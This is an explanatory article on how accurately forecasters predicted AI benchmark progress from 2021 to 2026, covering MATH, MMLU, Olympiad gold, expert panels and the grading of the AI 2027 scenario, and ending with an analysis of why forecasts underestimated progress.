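MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. An invented example is "A patient has high calcium and low phosphate in the blood. Which gland is most likely overactive: (a) the thyroid, (b) the parathyroid, (c) the adrenal or (d) the pituitary?" The answer is (b). Because there are four options, guessing scores about 25%, compared with almost nothing on MATH.

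In August 2021 the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. When MATH came out, at least one person told its makers it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

### The 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had helped to make MATH, commissioned the first contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years. Two of the benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can identify what people are doing in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness by testing whether a system can identify what is in a small picture that an attacker has altered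 slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow, result far out in the upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Too slow, result far out in the upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Slightly too slow |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Slightly too fast |

Many of the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The two vision results were also away from the centre of the forecasts, but forecasters had given them a reasonable amount of probability. In the contest's first year, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on both language-model tests, modestly overestimated it on one vision test and modestly underestimated it on the other.

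The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in June 2025. The best system almost reached that score three years early. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, and wrote in 2021 that he was not sure his own range would have extended to 50%.

### Were the forecasters or the contest at fault?

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained further on mathematical text, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the official result would have been the previous record of about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence and remarked on how much difference a single day had made. The comparison with the 2025 forecast is more convincing evidence of a large error, because a one-day delay would hardly have changed it.

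Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made forecasters look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part and published his predictions, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without the limit. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit.

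Steinhardt answered both this complaint and the suspicion that his forecasters had not tried very hard by pointing to a second forecast. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that put no limit on the shape of the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Since a record score can only rise, the group had given about three-quarters of its probability to outcomes that became impossible four years before 2026. This is a single forecast about a single benchmark, but neither objection applies to the group that made it.

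One reader of Steinhardt's results thought forecasters should have used a much wider distribution for a benchmark that few systems had yet attempted. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader acknowledged making this point with hindsight.

### The second year

In July 2022, when Minerva was already public, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he compared with other people's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained further on mathematical problems raised the best MATH score to 69.6%, and GPT-4 itself raised the best MMLU score to 86.4%. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

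The Metaculus community's forecast from the same day in July was very similar to Steinhardt's but predicted a little more progress, and he judged it slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks and did worse. Their MATH range was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2%. Some of them may not have updated old forecasts. A few people also knew much more than the rest. One participant sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

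Metaculus's forecast changed after July 2022. Its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) drew 60 forecasters, whose final median for 2023 was 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range, so the final forecast somewhat overestimated progress.

The direction of this error depends on the contest's rules. The GPT-4 paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but the contest disqualified it because its training used data that the rules did not allow. Counting that method would have raised the score to nearly 80%, and Metaculus's median would have slightly underestimated progress instead of overestimating it. Six weeks after the deadline, another paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run its own programs, which the rules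 also prohibited. People who made the benchmark argued that running programs lets a system try a thousand possible answers until one fits, which tests something other than problem-solving.

To rank the AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) from the second contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, Steinhardt also had to find a stand-in for the results, because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023. He used Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023. A well-judged 95th percentile has a 5% chance of being too low. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 had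 been only 55%, apparently because they had missed the news about Minerva.

In his final ranking, he tied with Metaculus for first, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. The ranking included his own forecasts and covered two questions, which he said was very few. He also checked his reasoning from July 2022, when he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought it easy to imagine them adding 14 points in total. The actual gain was 19 points, mostly from sources he had listed, though he had forgotten that larger models are also trained on more text.

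Steinhardt changed his view of experts after these results. In 2022 he had argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters, but he based this on conversations and his own surprise, because nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts in advance. A year later he suggested that researchers forecast better when they have to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, than they do in casual conversation. People who volunteer forecasts may also be more accurate than those who don't.

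Later summaries have blurred the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Steinhardt's 2023 percentiles alongside the claim that experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did, a view he had just abandoned. Sarma and colleagues write that machine learning researchers "had improved their calibration" by the second year, but this can't be checked because no forecasts from researchers were recorded in the first year.

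### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament mainly concerned the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but it also included short-range questions to show who forecast well. Participants first answered alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. Incentives rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

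All accounts give 169 participants, but two posts written with the institute differ on the size of each group. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and Hadshar counts the reverse. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI. The experts covered all the tournament's subjects, and only about 30 of them answered as AI specialists. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of an earlier forecasting tournament, helped recruit the superforecasters. The organisers found the experts partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so Williams warns against treating them as typical of their fields.

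By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this is the forecast. For a benchmark score, it is best read as the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved, because the chance of any exact figure is almost zero. For example, if AI scored 88%, a forecaster who had given a 25% chance to scores above 80% and a 10% chance to scores above 88% had assigned 10% to that result.

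| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress on every question, and the superforecasters were further off each time. But a figure of 25% is not a serious error, since a well-calibrated forecaster would see a result that high one time in four. The three benchmark results also seem to fall within both groups' 95th percentiles, though only just for the superforecasters on MMLU. Metaculus forecasters had given even odds that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

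By a rough calculation, the three benchmarks are good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little from language models, but weak evidence that the experts did. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, the probability it assigned to results at least as high as the actual ones should average 50%. Across the three benchmarks, it averaged 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30.0% for the experts. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters about one time in 120, and as low as the experts about one time in eight. The questions are not independent, because better language models raise all three scores together, so averages this low would happen by chance more often than that.

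The Olympiad question should be excluded from that calculation. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it is exposed to the surprisingly-early bias, unlike the benchmark questions, which resolved on a set date.

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

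Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks such as MATH, where assuming no change in June 2022 would have been very inaccurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions had no consistent relation to their beliefs about long-term dangers.

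### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students. Its six problems require full proofs, not just a correct final number, and are much harder than most problems in MATH. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals.

After arguing about whether AI would advance steadily or in sudden jumps, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. By February 2022, Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano expected steadier progress, so early success at such a difficult task counted against his view.

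Scores on MATH jumped four months later with Minerva. That July, one person who looked at Metaculus's question on when AI would win Olympiad gold was surprised by how little the forecast date had shifted. It may have shifted so little because few people were forecasting on the question. The tournament's participants finished their forecasts in October 2022, when Minerva's result was available to all of them, and still gave only 2.3% and 8.6%.

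In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a system that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the lowest score that earned gold that year. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers.

The Brier scores for gold by 2025 are about 0.95 for the superforecasters, 0.84 for the tournament's experts, at least 0.85 for Christiano and at most 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was the closest of the four, but he too had thought he might be overestimating the chance, and we can't tell from his stated "above 16%" how much higher he would have gone. The outcome was about twice as likely on his numbers as on Christiano's, which is real but fairly weak evidence for his side of a disagreement about the overall course of AI progress.

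The systems only just reached the gold threshold, and slightly harder problems could have delayed the event to a later year. A group that gave it a 2.3% chance would still have underestimated progress unless the delay had been long. Forecasters whose median dates were only a year or two too late might well have been judged differently.

### Metaculus's wider record

Results on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad became famous because they surprised people, so a fair test of forecasters has to include obscure AI questions too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes two earlier attempts at such a test. The first, in July 2021, examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

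That study appeared a month before Steinhardt's contest opened, so all of its questions had resolved before the jump on MATH. It can't show whether forecasters adjusted well to the language models that followed, but it does make it less likely that Metaculus users habitually underestimated AI.

The second analysis, from March 2023, found that Metaculus forecasters had worse Brier scores on some AI questions than on the site's questions as a whole. Accuracy was lower on questions where forecasters updated more often and where, by the analysis's measure, the updates carried less information. Either AI was harder to predict or forecasters were worse at predicting it, but Brier scores don't show whether they underestimated the pace of progress.

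*Takeaways* covers a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. *Takeaways* scores the closing forecast on each question. A closing forecast can include news that arrived long after the question opened, so this method may miss errors that forecasters made early and later corrected. On MATH, the crowd's July 2022 forecast was near the result and its closing forecast was several points above it, so scoring the two separately would lead to different conclusions about the crowd's accuracy.

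Forecasters disagreed at the time about how much the contest should change their minds. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one commenter argued that since the recent forecasts had all been too slow, human-level AI would probably also arrive sooner than expected. Another replied that these were only a few data points, and that MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question about AI, but not by enough to strongly outweigh the July 2021 study.

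## Whether later forecasters corrected the error

By 2025, people who followed AI forecasting knew about the large errors on MATH and MMLU. If forecasters learn from such mistakes, their later errors should be smaller and split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates. But the later forecasters were mostly different people, so an improvement could come from learning or from a change in who was answering.

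### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest. Of the respondents, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less of it. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

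Five of the questions were about benchmarks that test skills useful in AI research. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3, which sharply raised two of them just as the survey began.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where human experts score 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
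| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too slow |
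| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

All of these questions had the same fixed date, so the surprisingly-early bias doesn't affect them. The benchmark forecasts were much better than the 2021 contest's first-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Between 127 and 149 people gave an 80% range for each benchmark, and on average 81% of those ranges contained the result.

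The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because the overall median fell between two errors. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later respondents seem to have slightly overcorrected after seeing the jump, though part of their overshoot may come from the 24% starting score, which was from OpenAI's own tests. On Epoch AI's tests, which settled the question, o3 scored at most about 18.7%.

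A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Many whose Cybench forecasts were too low expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies train their models hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and couldn't fully explain why the best score had stopped at 81%, since the models it had tested had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. A few RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the highest possible average score, which suggests that those respondents hadn't checked the maximum.

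Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks no more accurately than the rest. They scored slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Respondents made their largest error on annualised revenue, which is a company's current income scaled up to a full year. The actual total was almost double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result.

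Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving a Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. If the ratings were independent, these probabilities would imply about a 12% chance of all three rising, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts underestimated progress. Many respondents had doubted that models could reach the higher weapons rating, either by inventing truly new threats or by giving useful help to people with only basic training. They seem to have been wrong about the second.

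Respondents overestimated how quickly the public would start to worry. Some expected job losses or safety fears to make technology a leading political concern, but its standing in the polls barely changed. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number.

AI Digest opened a similar survey for 2026, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nobody can score the answers properly until the year ends.

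### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a longer study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for numerical forecasts and written reasons. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute plans to continue the study until 2028, long enough to see whose forecasts improve.

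Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI won gold in July 2025, a month after the panel started.

The panel's forecasts for programming were nevertheless much too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025, five years before the date of the 33% forecast. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the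 panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a model an 80% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts two hours. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

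METR published a new measurement, of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Anthropic had released the model on 7 April. Todd reports that AI had reached the three-hour mark by April, so a model that met the public's forecast for December already existed when the survey opened. Respondents who answered before 8 May couldn't have known METR's result.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
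|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Public: 3 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 | Too slow |
| Work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | Too slow |
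| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |

Todd's title overstates the case, because he published his scores on 24 October 2026, when the surprisingly-early bias still applied to forecasts for the end of the year. His own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year may turn out too high. The bias doesn't affect the question about AI at work, because its fixed date has passed. Forecasters had expected the share to stay about the same as in November 2024, but it rose by more than a third. The error on LiveCodeBench Pro was also too large for a few late results elsewhere to make the panel look well calibrated on benchmarks.

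On FrontierMath, newsletter readers did better than a panel chosen for its expertise. Todd made his forecasts after joining the panel in August 2025, and says he expected faster progress than most members. Yet AI reached the score he forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 with less information, since many answered months before Todd did.

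There are some signs that forecasters have adjusted. In 2022, superforecasters gave lower chances than experts to high scores and Olympiad gold, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on time horizons than the experts did. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Todd believes his forecasts improved after late 2025, when he began to rely on the faster trend since 2024 instead of forecasting midway between it and the older one. He also reports that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

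Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were probably less accurate. Todd cites the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem by about 2054. These are famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which could take years, the actual wait will have been about 0.06 times the forecast wait, a lower ratio than for anything in the 2016 survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

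The panel's view of the broader future is harder to score. Its members were asked what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality, and the answer was 23%. Gizmodo reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But a forecaster who was almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who was only guessing. The institute has since reworded its report to make the distinction clear.

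### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies overestimated the pace of progress. Late in 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades prominent predictions, marks all three as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

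Musk's forecast clearly failed. Amodei's failed too, though he was right to expect a rapid change. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. So even at a company that builds coding models, the share had not clearly reached 90% after 14 months, which puts the ratio above 2.3. Amodei's forecast also covered code in general, and most companies use AI less than Anthropic does.

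Altman's statement is closer to a remark than a forecast, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce and gave no probability. The best evidence in his favour comes from coding, where Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. General-purpose agents that book trips or order food did not find many users that year, so "missed" is a reasonable but strict verdict.

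AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit in five settled predictions, but this tally is not a fair measure of forecasters, because the site picks the loudest claims and uses AI models to check its verdicts. The one hit is the Olympiad gold medal. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting the win, but he had only put the chance at "above 16%".

Todd suggests a rule of thumb for company leaders: if they expect something in six months, expect it in six to eighteen. That corresponds to ratios between 1 and 3. Amodei made a more ambitious prediction in January 2025 that is still open. He said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's version checkable, and its author concludes that it probably won't come true. He credits the company for making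 a prediction at all, but wishes it had named intermediate steps so that people could tell earlier whether the prediction was on course.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grading

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, does include intermediate steps. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and then speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human ability. The story followed what its authors thought was roughly the most likely course, which was faster than their median forecasts. If they had judged well, actual progress would more likely than not be somewhat slower than in the story.

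To grade their predictions for 2025, the authors divided the actual pace of change by the pace in the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%, with large differences between quantities:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
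- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path in their original graph, which contained an error.

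The overall figure also depends on how one averages. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected that even the category average hid the weakest result, AI's speed-up of the companies' own software research, which was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and that revenue is a better sign of real usefulness. In September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

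In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the project had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done badly. It said its largest error was on public concern about AI, the same mistake AI Digest's respondents made. The consolidation of China's AI companies under the state that it predicted had not happened either. Kokotajlo used the grade to adjust his own forecast. The scenario had automated programming arriving about 1.75 years after publication, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, or mid-2027.

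The forecasters' individual estimates moved later during 2025, and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than the three expected. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

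Three months later, the group concluded that even these forecasts had been too slow. On 5 November METR published an investigation of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that the use of AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, about five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The whole group now expects an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in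 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

If METR is right, some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress still underestimated the quantity they cared about most. But the 1.7 comes from applying a guess, that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, to METR's estimate of 1.9. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, that estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be less than 10%. The public version of METR's report also lacks some of the supporting evidence. Others had expected much less. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

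Evidence from everyday work suggests that some later forecasts were instead too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Naam did not have equally detailed data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

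Both findings could be right, because AI does better on some kinds of work than on others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster acknowledges that he underestimated this difference. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's. A forecaster who applied METR's trend to all this work would have greatly underestimated AI's progress on easily checked software tasks and overestimated it on ordinary work.

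## Why the forecasts were too slow

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, so general caution can't explain the whole record. But the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and the 2022 forecasts for language tasks, mostly underestimated progress. People have proposed several causes, but each fails to explain at least one case.

### A short, flat trend

In 2021, the early MATH scores gave no indication that models would reach 50%. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. The paper described accuracy as "increasing very slowly" and estimated that, if the trend held, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%.

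Making the model 15 times larger had added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. About fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 43.4% for a version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters. GPT-3, the largest model in the 2021 comparison, had 175 billion.

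Part of the mistake was to draw a straight line through percentages. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Statisticians straighten such a curve by converting each score *p* into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Forecasters expected the top score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%, a gain more than seven times the forecast in percentage points. The error is smaller in log-odds, which rise in a straight line when scores follow a logistic S-curve. The starting score has log-odds of −2.60, the forecast −1.93 and the result 0.01, so forecasters expected a gain of about 0.7 and the actual gain was about 2.6, still about four times the forecast.

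Using log-odds would not have fixed the projection based on model size either. Extending the GPT-2 scores in log-odds gives about 10^19 parameters for a score of 40%, which is still absurdly large. The trend came from models that differed in size and little else.

On the hacking benchmark Cybench, many respondents whose 2025 forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend at all, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Thinking about S-curves can also mislead forecasters. Some respondents expected the SWE-bench Verified score to climb quickly because they thought 72% was on the steep part of the curve, but an S-curve of this kind is steepest at 50%. Their median forecast of 88% was too high. It required a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 0.51.

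### Several new techniques at once

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues published enough scores to estimate how much each factor contributed to most of the gain.

| Step | MATH score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result (GPT-2) | 6.9% | | |
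| A much larger general model (PaLM, 540 billion parameters) | 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Further training on mathematical text (Minerva) | 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.66 |
| Voting among 64 answers | 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 |

In voting, the model solves the same problem many times and submits its most common answer. This helps because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, while correct attempts give the same one. Voting raised the accuracy of each of the three sizes of Minerva by about 0.7 in log-odds, slightly more than the entire improvement forecasters had expected by June 2022.

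Model size had a larger effect than the table shows. Without voting, the smallest Minerva model scored 14.1% and the largest 33.6%, although both had trained on the same kind of mathematical text.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers, has no row in the table because Minerva used it throughout. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing out solutions first made their models less accurate. A year later the technique worked well on larger models. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, Steinhardt cited a 40% boost for PaLM on a set of school word problems and smaller gains on other tasks. Someone who had read the 2021 result would reasonably have left chain-of-thought prompting out of a forecast.

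One good clue came in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues reported that they had also trained models on exercises from Khan Academy, a teaching website, and on computer-generated problems. This training made a model with 0.1 billion parameters about as good as one 130 times larger without it. They also said, mostly correctly, that large gains would need new algorithms, but nobody could tell from the scores how soon the techniques would arrive or that one laboratory would combine them.

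Steinhardt tried to forecast the next year's gain by listing techniques that might produce it. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he compared that list with his best guess at what had raised the score to 69.6%.

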